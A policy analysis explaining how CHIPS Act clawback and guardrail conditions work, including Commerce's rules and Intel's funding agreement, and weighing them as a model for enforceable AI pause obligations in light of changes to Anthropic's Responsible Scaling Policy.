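# Clawback Conditions in the CHIPS Act and Other Industrial Subsidies as a Model for AI Pause Obligations

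## What a subsidy clawback is and what an AI pause obligation is

A subsidy clawback is a government's right to demand back some or all of a subsidy if the company that received it breaks a condition. An AI pause obligation is an AI developer's binding duty to stop specified training or deployment of its models when a stated event occurs. Clawbacks are a familiar tool of industrial policy, while pause obligations exist mostly as proposals and as developers' promises about their own conduct. A government could in principle combine the two by giving AI developers money or computing power and taking it back from any developer that failed to pause.

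### Why subsidies carry conditions

A government subsidises a factory because it wants something the company would not supply without payment, such as jobs in a poor region or chips made domestically. Once the company has the money, its own interests may lead it to do something else, so grant contracts contain conditions. These may require the company to do something, like finish the building by a certain year, or to refrain from something, like opening a rival plant abroad.

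Suppose a government promises $100 million towards a chip plant. It can pay only after the company has built the plant with its own money and proved that it has done so. It can pay in instalments and withhold the later ones if the company falls short. It can pay early and claw the money back after a breach. If the support is a tax credit (a deduction from the company's tax bill), the tax authority can recapture it by adding the credit back to a later bill.

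These methods differ mostly in who holds the money when a dispute begins. A government that has not yet paid can simply withhold the money, while one that has paid must detect the breach, prove it and recover the money from a company that has probably spent it on buildings and equipment. Recapture is somewhat easier than an ordinary clawback because the tax authority already bills the company every year.

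A government that could always pay on proof of performance would hardly need clawbacks, which look like the worst of these tools. A company can prove that it has finished a factory, but it can't prove that it has kept a duty to refrain, such as staying out of a foreign market for ten years, until the period ends. A grant paid then would come too late to fund construction, so the government pays first and keeps a right to take the money back. A duty to pause AI development is also a duty to refrain and presents the same difficulty.

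Two more terms recur in both fields. The trigger is the event that brings a duty to repay or pause into force. The forfeit is what the company loses by breaking its condition: money repaid, payments withheld, or computing power withdrawn.

### The CHIPS Act in outline

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The American share of the world's chip-making capacity had fallen from around 37% in 1990 to roughly 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Members of Congress were also worried about competition from China and chip shortages during the pandemic. The Act provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department runs the programme and awards grants, loans and loan guarantees. A separate tax credit, which has its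 own recapture rule, initially covered 25% of the cost of factories and equipment, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025.

Commerce combines several of these methods in a single contract. *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the terms. Each project has milestones, such as completing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production, and Commerce pays once the company has proved that it reached one. The company can miss a milestone's anticipated date without penalty, but if it misses the later due date, it loses the payment tied to that milestone. The project as a whole has a clawback date, and if the company has not finished by then, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid. GAO found that by April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the direct funding it had awarded,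 and that recipients had met every due date so far, though some had missed anticipated dates.

Besides these duties to build, the Act imposes duties to refrain, through national-security conditions called guardrails. In outline, a recipient that materially expands advanced chip production in China within ten years can lose its whole grant, and a companion condition covers joint research and technology licensing. A company that receives a few billion dollars for a plant in Arizona has a few billion of its own free to spend on a plant elsewhere. Without the condition, American taxpayers might have helped pay for the Chinese capacity that worried Congress.

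### Pause obligations, and a promise that did not hold

An AI developer trains a model on large numbers of chips, often for months, and then deploys it to staff or customers. A pause obligation would require the developer to stop training, deployment or both after a trigger. The trigger might be, for example, a test showing that the model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, combined with the developer's failure to put matching safeguards in place. The pause would end when the safeguards were ready. It is an obligation only if someone other than the developer can enforce it.

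A voluntary promise lacks that, and competition makes the lack worse. If one of three similarly capable developers pauses for six months, it loses sales and probably some staff and investors. The danger to the world falls only a little, because the other two keep training, and it may even rise if they are the careless ones. Every developer can work this out beforehand, so each has a respectable argument for dropping its promise when keeping it would start to hurt its business. Because the promise is its own, a developer can also rewrite it instead of breaking it.

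Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was the first developer to publish a policy of this kind, and eleven others have since adopted similar ones. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels". The third level, for example, covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic was to train them only with security that made theft by criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely.

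Later versions made the promise more exact and more conditional. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would monitor a model's capabilities during training and compare them with those of an existing model that required third-level security. It would stop training if the new model was as capable and that security was not yet in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The board of directors could also amend the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

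In February 2026, the board's power to amend the policy mattered more than the footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, divides the old commitments into plans the company will carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry. It states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

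Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. Anthropic will delay if it has a very powerful model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The appendix does not cover a close race against a careless rival, when a company would lose the most by pausing and outsiders would most want a binding rule.

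In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models come out before such trials end. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards foreseen for later levels might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to be "currently not possible".

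The point about thresholds matters for any clawback, because a government must show that the trigger occurred to get its money back. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, add a related reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have led to costly safeguards or even a pause. A financial forfeit would strengthen that incentive, at least where developers judge their own models.

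Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up with the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if other developers did not follow. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader replied on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way, and that a company has not committed itself to anything it can change at any time. The reader has the stronger argument about what counts as a commitment. Williams and Freund are closer to Karnofsky. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they had doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one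 the company would not follow. Both sides' arguments support outside enforcement, because both recognize that Anthropic can change a policy it sets for itself.

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and its accompanying announcement named the February decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. "Weakened" is a fair description of the February change, but "quietly"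 is harder to defend because Anthropic published the new text with its reasons. Earlier in the year, the Center's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* made the more useful point that looser commitments speed up the race, and a faster race gives every developer a reason to loosen further.

AI developers do sometimes pause without a contract that obliges them to. OpenAI paused some of its work earlier in 2026. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was to last six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). But Anthropic chose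 when to pause and for how long, and the pause covered release, so it doesn't show what happens when a company would rather not stop. Amodei has asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### The analogy and its main weakness

A chipmaker that signs a CHIPS contract takes public money and agrees to forgo a profitable expansion in China. An AI developer under a pause condition would take public money or computing power and agree not to finish or sell a profitable model for a time. Either company would lose the support if it broke the agreement.

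The clawback fixes two faults in Anthropic's old promise, because an outside party holds the remedy and the company's board cannot change the text on its own. It might also ease the collective action problem. If a government attached the same condition to support that all the leading developers wanted, each could pause knowing that its domestic rivals had the same duty. The condition would not bind foreign developers or any company rich enough to turn down the support.

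The main difference is that the CHIPS condition restricts a side activity abroad, while a pause would stop an AI developer's core business. Samsung, which has an award of about $4.7 billion for factories in Texas, can respect every limit on its business in China and still build those factories and sell the chips. A pause would quite possibly stop the training run that the public support was paying for. Subsidised computing power is worth much less to a developer that is not allowed to train on it, so the reward for compliance would shrink when the pause began.

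Timing makes this worse. The limits on expansion in China apply from the day of the award, so a chipmaker can estimate their cost before it signs. A developer would be agreeing to a pause that might never come, or might come when its newest model was worth more than all the support it had received.

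## What CHIPS Act recipients may not do in China

Two fairly precise prohibitions in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section limit a recipient's business in China. The Expansion Clawback covers new production capacity in a foreign country of concern, and the Technology Clawback covers joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign partners. Congress left many of the difficult terms for the Commerce Department to define, which it did in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). The department proposed this regulation in March 2023, issued it in September and corrected it in December.

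Commerce expected the expansion limits to affect fewer than ten firms, all based outside the countries of concern but with existing plants there. Those firms have a lot at stake. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the US industry's trade body, China has about a fifth of the world's chip-making capacity, and foreign companies own roughly a third of that.

### What counts as an expansion

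For ten years from the date of its award, a recipient may not make a "significant transaction" that brings about a "material expansion" of chip-making capacity in China or another country of concern. The ban was still in force in June 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*. The tax credit carries a similar ban that runs for ten years from the day the equipment enters service, so a company that takes both the award and the credit may face more than ten years of restrictions. One commenter asked Commerce to align the two periods, but Commerce declined because Congress had fixed the term.

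Manufacturing means producing wafers (the thin discs on which chips are made), fabricating circuits on them, or packaging the finished chips. The definition excludes suppliers of raw materials such as polysilicon. It also excludes makers of chip-making equipment, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the CHIPS office. A recipient that makes specialist chemicals could therefore build a plant in China without breaching the Expansion Clawback, although the Technology Clawback would still apply to it.

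A company materially expands if it builds a new chip factory of any size or enlarges an existing plant by more than 5% of the capacity recorded in its agreement with Commerce. Growth at an existing plant counts if it comes from an added cleanroom (the filtered, dust-free space where chips are made), production line or other physical space. Commerce measures a fabrication plant's capacity in wafer starts per year (the number of blank wafers that can enter production) and a packaging plant's capacity in packages per year.

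A company whose plant has a recorded capacity of 1.2 million wafer starts a year, for example, may add 5%, or 60,000, over the whole ten years. It could build one extension for 40,000 wafer starts in the third year and another for 20,000 in the eighth. If the second extension provided 25,000 instead, the total would be 65,000 and the company would be in breach, although neither extension exceeded the limit alone. If the rule instead allowed 5% compound growth every year, the plant could reach about 1.95 million wafer starts by the end of the decade, compared with 1.26 million under the actual rule.

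### Why each agreement records a baseline

A percentage limit needs a clear baseline, and a chip plant's capacity can be defined in more than one way. In its March proposal, the Department of Commerce described an existing facility as one operating at the capacity "for which it was designed", but also defined it by its capacity when the company signed. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that these could be very different numbers. Plants often run below designed capacity because demand is weak, production is still ramping up or some machines have not arrived.

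Suppose the same plant was designed for 1.2 million wafer starts but had the machines for only 900,000 when the company signed. A baseline of 900,000 would set the ceiling at 945,000, while a baseline of the designed capacity would set it at 1.26 million. The 315,000 gap is more than five times the 60,000 the company and Commerce would otherwise dispute.

Under the final regulation, the Department of Commerce writes a capacity figure for each plant into the recipient's agreement, based on its assessment of past capacity measurements. If a plant is still being equipped, expanded or modernised, the Secretary may record its planned capacity or any suitable lower figure. The company and the government therefore agree on each plant's figure before any money is paid.

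The disagreement moves into the negotiation, where the company has every reason to argue for a high baseline, but Commerce has more leverage at that point than it would after paying the grant. A pause condition that compared a developer's next model with its current one would also need a baseline, such as the current model's test results or the computing power used to train it. For the same reason, it would be better for the two sides to record that baseline at signing.

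### Exceptions for older chips

Congress made exceptions for legacy semiconductors because it did not want the grants to disrupt supplies from older plants already operating in China. For logic chips, which process data, legacy means the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from around 2011, or older. Commerce set separate limits for memory, such as fewer than 128 layers for flash storage. A chip that Commerce considers critical to national security, such as one designed to resist radiation, does not count as legacy even if its technology is old.

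The ban does not apply to an existing legacy plant unless the company carries out "significant renovations", meaning added space that raises capacity by 10% or more over the term of the agreement. NIST describes this as permission to grow by 10%, but under the regulation's wording a plant that grows by exactly 10% loses the exemption, unless the agreement provided for the work. The plant in the example could therefore add just under 120,000 wafer starts.

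A company that wants to grow further, or to build a new legacy plant, must show that the plant "predominately serves the market" of a country of concern. Commerce takes this to mean that at least 85% of the plant's output, by value, goes into final products used or consumed there. A chip made in China doesn't count towards the 85% if it goes into a washing machine exported to Germany, even if the chipmaker sold it to an appliance factory in China.

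| Plant in China | Permitted growth over ten years | If recorded at 1.2 million wafer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plant, advanced chips | Up to 5% through added space | Up to 60,000 |
| Existing plant, legacy chips | Less than 10% through added space | Under 120,000 |
| New or greatly enlarged plant, legacy chips | No fixed cap if at least 85% of output serves the local market | No fixed cap |
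| New plant, advanced chips | None | Not applicable |

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the 85% test on practical grounds. Chipmakers sell to electronics manufacturers and distributors, often through several resales, and the association said that following each chip to its final user was difficult, if not impossible. It asked Commerce to look at where chips were shipped instead, or to lower the threshold to 70%. It argued that companies unsure of their figures would keep a safety margin, so an 85% threshold would in practice be 90% or more.

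The Department of Commerce refused both requests. Counting shipments would have let a company treat chips as consumed in China even when a Chinese factory was about to export them inside other goods. Instead of protecting companies that made honest mistakes about the threshold, Commerce told them to develop better tracking. That answer fits the purpose of the exception, but a company may still struggle to tell when it has breached the condition.

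The definition of "legacy" can also change. Congress told Commerce to consider at least every two years whether to add technologies to the category, because a chip that is advanced today will be ordinary before a ten-year term ends. At the start, however, Commerce resisted the industry's request to include every chip of the 28-nanometre generation with flat transistors, whatever its exact dimensions. It argued that a company could then develop an improved version of its 28-nanometre process and expand production of it in China. A fixed capability threshold for AI models would also become outdated, probably faster, and a government would have to decide in advance who could change it and in which direction.

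### Better chips from the same building

The Expansion Clawback limits how much a plant can produce, but it does not stop the plant from making more advanced chips. According to the Department of Commerce, recipients may upgrade the technology in their existing foreign plants if overall capacity does not increase and they comply with export controls, the separate rules under which the US government restricts shipments of sensitive technology. The company in the example could replace its machines and move all 1.2 million wafer starts to a more advanced process without materially expanding its capacity, and its chips might be much more capable. Whether it could get the machines would depend on export controls.

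Even the limit on quantity has a weakness. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that new machines usually process more wafers than the ones they replace, so an ordinary upgrade can raise capacity. Under the final wording, growth counts only if it is "due to the addition of" physical space. A company that got 8% more wafers from faster machines in its existing cleanroom would therefore seem to comply. But Commerce's accompanying commentary describes the 5% allowance as sufficient for ordinary upgrades, which makes little sense if upgrades never use up the allowance. The company would have the better argument based on the rule's text.

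The simplest AI pause condition to write would also limit quantity, by forbidding a developer to use more than a certain amount of computing power in a training run. The developer could then look for better training methods and produce a more dangerous model within the limit. Commerce could tolerate the equivalent gap in the CHIPS Act rules because export controls already covered the quality of the technology. A pause condition would need either separate rules on quality or a trigger based on the model's capabilities, which are much harder to measure than wafers.

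### Research and licensing

Under the Technology Clawback, a recipient forfeits its whole award if it "knowingly" engages in joint research or technology licensing with a foreign entity of concern on a technology or product that raises national security concerns. The prohibition lasts for the term of the award, which may be shorter or longer than ten years.

Foreign entities of concern include companies organised or based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and companies elsewhere in which those governments hold at least 25% of the votes, board seats or equity. The Department of Commerce adds up the holdings of several such owners, so a firm would meet the definition if four Chinese companies each held 7%. Whether an individual is covered depends on location as well as nationality. An Iranian working in Russia is covered, but a Chinese citizen working lawfully in South Korea is not.

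The word "knowingly" has no counterpart in the Expansion Clawback, so a company that miscalculates its capacity can breach that clawback without realising it. Before Commerce had defined the word, the law firm Orrick concluded in *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022) that Congress did not appear to be aiming at unintentional acts. That is still broadly right, but Commerce's definition covers awareness of a high probability that a fact is true, as well as actual knowledge. Commerce may infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts, for example by declining to ask who owns its research partner.

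An AI developer might be similarly tempted to skip a test whose result could oblige it to pause. A definition of knowledge like this one would help, but only if there was already some evidence of danger for the developer to ignore, so a duty to run the test would be safer.

Congress also required the Secretary to tell companies which technologies raised concerns before work on those technologies could breach the condition. Commerce treated publication of the September 2023 regulation as that notice. A safe harbour covered research and licensing already under way, but only if the company listed them in its agreement. One commenter had warned that recipients might rush into new projects and claim they were old ones. The list helps prevent this, and Commerce can also require a company to end an existing project before it receives an award.

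The March proposal would have covered much routine business. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that it applied to patent licences, work on international technical standards, warranty service and the design files that companies send to outside packaging firms. Commerce exempted all four, some with limits. Patent licences, for example, need not reveal any secrets, because patents are already public.

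NIST refused an exception for fundamental research, reasoning that joint work could build on public knowledge in ways that benefit the foreign partner. It also refused one for equipment makers that test chemicals with their suppliers. An export licence does not excuse a recipient either, since NIST describes the clawback as potentially more restrictive than export licensing. One advantage of using a subsidy to impose a pause is that a government can ask more of a company it is paying than it asks of everyone else.

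### Parents, subsidiaries and joint ventures

A large chipmaker is usually a group of companies, and the one that signs the agreement may not be the one that builds in China. Congress therefore applied the Expansion Clawback to the recipient's whole "affiliated group", a term from tax law, where the usual test is ownership of 80% of a company's stock or voting power. Congress also set aside the tax code's normal exclusion of foreign companies, so a wholly owned Chinese subsidiary counts.

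The Department of Commerce had proposed a threshold of 50%, but it adopted the one Congress had chosen after commenters pointed out the discrepancy. The difference matters most for joint ventures. If a recipient owns 60% of a Chinese chipmaker, that company falls outside the affiliated group. The clawback still covers the recipient's own transactions with the joint venture, and general legal principles may sometimes treat the venture's acts as the recipient's. It would be harder to apply the clawback to a joint venture that expanded with its own profits.

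For the Technology Clawback, Congress mentioned only the recipient. The Department of Commerce's March draft also covered the recipient's affiliates, and companies objected that the department had no authority to include them. Commerce accepted that the statutory clawback covered the recipient alone, but it worried that a parent company could evade the clawback by setting up a subsidiary to receive the grant and carrying out the forbidden research itself.

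Commerce therefore used its general power over contract terms to add conditions that let it recover up to the full award if any related company does what the recipient may not do. A related company is one that controls the recipient, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, and no 80% threshold applies. Commerce may choose a milder remedy when a related company is responsible, whereas Congress requires full recovery when the recipient itself breaches the Technology Clawback.

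An AI developer could use the same manoeuvre. One subsidiary could accept public computing power and stop training on the agreed day while a sister company kept training on private chips. A pause condition would need at least the broad control test, because under the 80% test a majority-owned venture below that threshold could keep training.

### Nine months of drafting

Senator Cotton's office posted a draft amendment that would have prohibited any transaction involving the expansion of chip production in China. The enacted version covers only "significant" transactions involving "material" expansion. These qualifiers keep companies from losing a grant over something trivial, but both terms needed definitions.

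In March 2023, the Department of Commerce proposed treating a transaction as significant if it was worth $100,000 or more, counting a series of transactions over the whole term together. The department wanted a clear figure that would catch even modest expansions. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the figure extraordinarily low and said that replacing a single piece of equipment or upgrading a ventilation system would almost certainly exceed it. Over ten years, practically any working plant would pass the threshold through unrelated purchases.

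The association was right that the test would have excluded almost nothing. In September, Commerce dropped the figure and left the definition of a significant transaction to each agreement, noting that different thresholds might suit different applicants. This was sensible for the companies, but nobody can tell from the regulation alone what threshold applies to a particular recipient.

Commerce's March definition of material expansion counted added equipment as well as space and measured capacity by the month. Companies complained that routine equipment replacements could put them in breach and that a single busy month could distort the result. Commerce removed the reference to equipment and switched to annual measurement, but kept the 5% limit, which the industry had wanted to double. It also kept the 10% limit for legacy plants. The industry argued that Congress had exempted existing legacy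 plants outright and had never mentioned "significant renovations". Commerce replied that without such a limit, a company could avoid the ban on new factories by greatly expanding an old one.

Commerce also considered the new measure, cleanroom space, substantially easier to monitor than output, which rises and falls with demand. The industry association had made a similar point about physical expansions. Both sides could therefore support a trigger that combined a numerical limit with a visible event, new construction. An AI trigger would be easier to enforce if it also included something an outsider could observe, such as the start of a large training run.

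But the rewriting also introduced a serious mistake by defining material expansion, in the September text, as growth in the capacity of "an existing facility". Read literally, this meant a recipient could lose its grant for adding 6% to the capacity of an existing advanced plant but not for building a new one next door. Commerce had received 27 submissions on its proposal, but the commenters had no chance to notice the mistake because Commerce changed the wording after the comment period closed.

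The regulation took effect on 24 November 2023, but for about five weeks the official definition did not clearly cover new factories, which were what Congress most wanted to prevent. On 28 December, the Department of Commerce published a correction that added "any construction of a new facility for semiconductor manufacturing" to the definition. The department called the omission inadvertent and argued, convincingly, that everyone had understood new factories to be the main target.

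Commerce could make that correction alone, without another round of comments, because the usual federal rule-making procedure does not apply to grants. It has less freedom with the figures and definitions in a signed agreement, which the regulation allows it to amend by mutual consent. If a government found a similar gap in a pause condition after signing, it might need the consent of the developer it wanted to stop before it could close the gap.

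## How a suspected breach becomes a repayment

Suppose the company whose Chinese plant has a recorded capacity of 1.2 million wafer starts makes advanced chips there and wants to add 100,000 more, which exceeds its allowance of 60,000. Commerce has already paid it $2 billion for a factory in the United States. Whether it must repay that money depends largely on whether it reports the plan before building.

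### From notice to final finding

Under the Department of Commerce's regulation, a recipient must notify the Secretary of any planned significant transaction that may materially expand its chip production in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. The chief executive or an equivalent officer certifies the notice, which describes the parties, their owners, the chips the plant makes now and the capacity it would have afterwards. Commerce can reject the notice, ask for more information, or accept it and open a review.

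The Secretary can also open a review without notice from the company. In either case, the Secretary consults the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The following deadlines then apply.

| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce makes an initial finding | 90 days | 90 days |
| The company asks for reconsideration | 14 days | 104 days |
| Commerce makes a final finding | 60 days | 164 days |
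| The company certifies that it has stopped | 45 days | 209 days |

If a company does not ask for reconsideration, the initial finding becomes final after the 14 days, which shortens the process to at most 149 days.

A case can take much longer than 209 days. When Commerce asks for more information, its clock pauses until it decides the answer is sufficient. The clock also pauses during a government shutdown. If the company took 40 days to answer one request and a shutdown lasted another 30, the total would rise to 279 days. According to NIST, Commerce may also agree in writing to extend or suspend the company's own deadlines.

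The start of the Secretary's 90-day review period is a little uncertain. Under the U.S. Code, the period starts when the Secretary receives the company's notice, but Commerce counts from the day it accepts the notice as complete. One commenter asked for a ten-day limit on the completeness check, which Commerce refused because a company might send a large amount of material. Without a limit, weeks could pass before the 90 days begin.

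A seven-month review is tolerable for chip plants. Commerce expects new capacity to take several years to start operating, so the review could easily end before the extension had produced anything. An AI developer could finish training a model and release it in that time.

The regulation also contains no separate duty to halt work while Commerce decides. A company that keeps building risks committing the breach, but it doesn't have to stop and certify that it has stopped until Commerce makes a final finding. Commerce can suspend further payments after an initial finding. A pause condition would probably have to reverse this order, requiring the developer to stop when the trigger appears and dispute it afterwards.

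### Why it pays to ask first

If the company in the example reported its planned expansion and Commerce found it prohibited, the company could abandon the plan, certify within 45 days that it had done so, and keep its $2 billion. A false certification could lead to criminal prosecution. If the company had already carried out the expansion, the regulation provides for recovery of the full grant even if the company then stops, unless the Secretary waives recovery.

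That difference gives companies a strong reason to report their plans, but Commerce created most of it. Congress gave companies 45 days to remedy a violation involving a planned transaction, and ordered recovery from those that fail to do so. It did not directly address an expansion that the government discovers only after the company has finished it. Commerce covered that case in its regulation and its contracts, so a company that objected would also have to explain why it had signed the contract.

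The company would have limited room to object to an Expansion Clawback in court, because Congress exempted the Secretary's functions under it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company could probably still dispute the debt if the government sued to collect it. The exemption does not cover the Technology Clawback, which Congress placed in a different paragraph.

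The Secretary must also notify the relevant committees of Congress within 60 days of finding a violation of the expansion ban, after giving the company a chance to respond. The notice explains how the Secretary reached the finding and what the department plans to do. The public may learn much less, because the records companies supply are largely confidential by law.

### Mandatory recovery and waivers

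Congress used the words "shall recover" in both clawbacks, but it gave the Secretary an alternative to recovery in only one. The Technology Clawback has no such alternative, so a company that breaches it cannot keep its award by ending the research or cancelling the licence.

That clawback also follows a different procedure. Once Commerce opens a review, the company has three business days to supply any information it requests, unless Commerce grants more time. Commerce has no deadline for its initial finding. The company then has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce must make its final finding within 45 days of the initial one. One commenter asked for a chance to negotiate a milder remedy, but Commerce replied that the Act compelled full recovery.

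Under the Expansion Clawback, the Secretary can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which amends the company's contract to reduce the risk to national security, and waive repayment. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft posted by Senator Cotton's office had the 45-day remedy and the order to recover the full grant, but not the waiver, which appears in the enacted version. Congress has not changed either clawback since August 2022, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

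Commerce interpreted its waiver power broadly. Congress described a company "planning" a prohibited transaction, but the regulation also allows a mitigation agreement after the company has carried one out, and it permits partial waivers. If the company breaks the mitigation agreement, the Secretary "may" recover the full grant, so even a second breach does not automatically lead to repayment.

Neither Congress nor Commerce specified what a company must offer. The chipmaker in the example might keep its new building but use it only for legacy chips, or remove enough production lines to return to its allowance. NIST promises to grant no exemptions or special licences, but it will consider mitigation agreements "where feasible". A company that keeps its grant and part of its expansion under such an agreement may see little difference between that and a special licence.

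A Secretary could have good reasons to waive repayment. The Department of Commerce acknowledged that recovering the money could harm a company's finances and affect its willingness or ability to continue building in the United States. It thought companies would be very unlikely to abandon their American plants, because they would already have spent heavily on them and promised chips to customers. Still, a company in financial trouble could warn the Secretary that repayment would endanger the factory the government wanted, and the warning would be more believable if the factory were only half built.

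Mandatory recovery avoids that negotiation, though it is less automatic than it looks. Under the regulation, the Secretary "may" review suspected joint research and "may" make an initial finding, so a Secretary who thought it excessive to take back a whole grant could leave a doubtful case alone. An openly negotiated waiver, reported to Congress, would be better than that.

An AI pause condition would raise the same choice. A developer might offer better security or outside testing in return for permission to continue, which would sometimes be reasonable. But the developer would have the most to gain from delaying the pause when its model was nearly finished. If the government allowed waivers at all, it would be safer to negotiate them only after the developer had paused.

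### When the debt becomes due

After a final finding, the grant becomes a debt to the US government unless the Secretary waives recovery. Commerce can collect the debt itself or refer the matter to the Department of Justice. Interest runs from the date of the final notice, not from the breach or the original payment.

This is lenient towards a company that hides a breach. If Commerce discovered the extension five years after the chipmaker received its $2 billion, the use of that money would have been worth $500 million at 5% simple interest. The company would repay the grant but keep this benefit and any profit from the extra chips. A pause condition could charge interest from the day the developer should have stopped, which would at least remove the reward for concealment.

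### The remedies in Intel's contract

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement*, signed in November 2024, turned these powers into contract terms. Intel and Commerce amended it in August 2025, but the original is still a useful example of what the department could obtain from a large recipient. Under the original terms, Intel could receive up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, including $65 million for workforce training.

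The contract listed five clawback events. Two were breaches of the guardrails. The other three were failing to complete a project by its clawback date, failing to use it for its authorised purpose of making chips, and disposing of project property in breach of the agreement.

The amount Commerce could recover depended on the event. If Intel finished a factory late, Commerce could recover money progressively, considering the expected delay, the plant's production and the reasons for the delay. It could take no more than 20% if it expected Intel to finish within a year of the clawback date. If Intel sold property improperly, Commerce could demand the proceeds. A breach of the guardrails put the payments for every project at risk, so if Intel built a prohibited plant in China, it could lose its money for Ohio as well as Arizona.

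#### If someone bought Intel

The agreement also let Commerce demand back all or part of the direct funding if control of Intel changed, for example if an investor acquired 35% of the company or Intel did not survive a merger. This right lasted until all the projects were complete or until the end of June 2031, whichever came first.

Some transactions could avoid this under certain conditions. The investor had to be able to finance the projects, and the deal had to be unlikely to push Intel's credit rating below investment grade. Intel also had to continue its American manufacturing strategy and, together with its chip-making subsidiary, spend at least $5 billion a year on semiconductor research in the United States. The exception did not apply if a foreign entity of concern took control.

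An AI pause condition would need similar terms, and they would have to cover sales of assets as well as shares. Otherwise a developer could transfer its model and chips to a new owner that had never accepted the duty to pause.

#### Withholding money and seeking a court order

During a default, Commerce could withhold payments, terminate the award, reject Intel's future CHIPS applications and begin proceedings to bar the company from other federal business. It also had a right of set-off, so it could deduct Intel's debt from money it owed Intel. This would be quicker than suing, but it would help only if Commerce still owed Intel money.

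Intel could not use the contract's ordinary dispute procedure to delay a guardrail case. That procedure could last 180 days and suspend many of Commerce's other remedies, but not the guardrail remedies. If Intel failed to preserve its records after Commerce announced a review, the failure would count as evidence against it.

For a pause, the most useful term in Intel's agreement is specific performance, a court order requiring a party to do what it promised. Intel accepted that money would not adequately compensate the government for breaches of certain duties, including the guardrails. Commerce could therefore ask a court to order Intel to comply, without proving a financial loss or posting a bond. Intel also promised not to oppose such an order by arguing that money would be enough. That promise mistakenly refers to a "Section 8.4(a)" that the agreement does not contain, but a court would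 probably understand what the drafters meant.

A similar term would let a government ask a judge to stop an AI developer's training run, as well as demand its money back. The judge would have to act within days and would need clear enough evidence of the trigger to justify an urgent order.

#### Whether repayment ends the duty

Intel had a "Right to Repay", which let it resolve a clawback event by returning the money, unless it had deliberately caused the event in order to use this right. It also could not use the right if Commerce had waived the event or had begun the dispute procedure within 30 days of receiving notice. After a breach of the guardrails, Intel would have to return all the direct funding it had received, repay any outstanding government-backed loans under the programme and give up the unused part of its award.

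After repayment, Intel would still be bound by the guardrails and the rest of the agreement, except with respect to the event it had resolved. A second expansion in China would be a new breach. The Expansion Clawback would remain in force even if the parties terminated the agreement. The ban on Intel's own joint research and licensing would continue after repayment but end if the agreement were terminated.

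But Commerce could recover little money for that second breach. The agreement capped Intel's total liability at the funds it had received, except for fraud and certain third-party claims, and Intel would already have returned those funds. Commerce would have to enforce the duty still in the contract through a court order or the threat of excluding Intel from federal business, because a breach would otherwise cost Intel almost nothing.

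It is less clear whether Intel could keep the first expansion after making the repayment. Intel could argue that repayment had resolved the event, so it no longer had to close the new plant. Commerce could answer that the guardrail annex separately required Intel to stop, and that the annex took precedence over the main text where the two conflicted. Commerce would have the better argument, but the agreement leaves the point open when one more sentence could have settled it.

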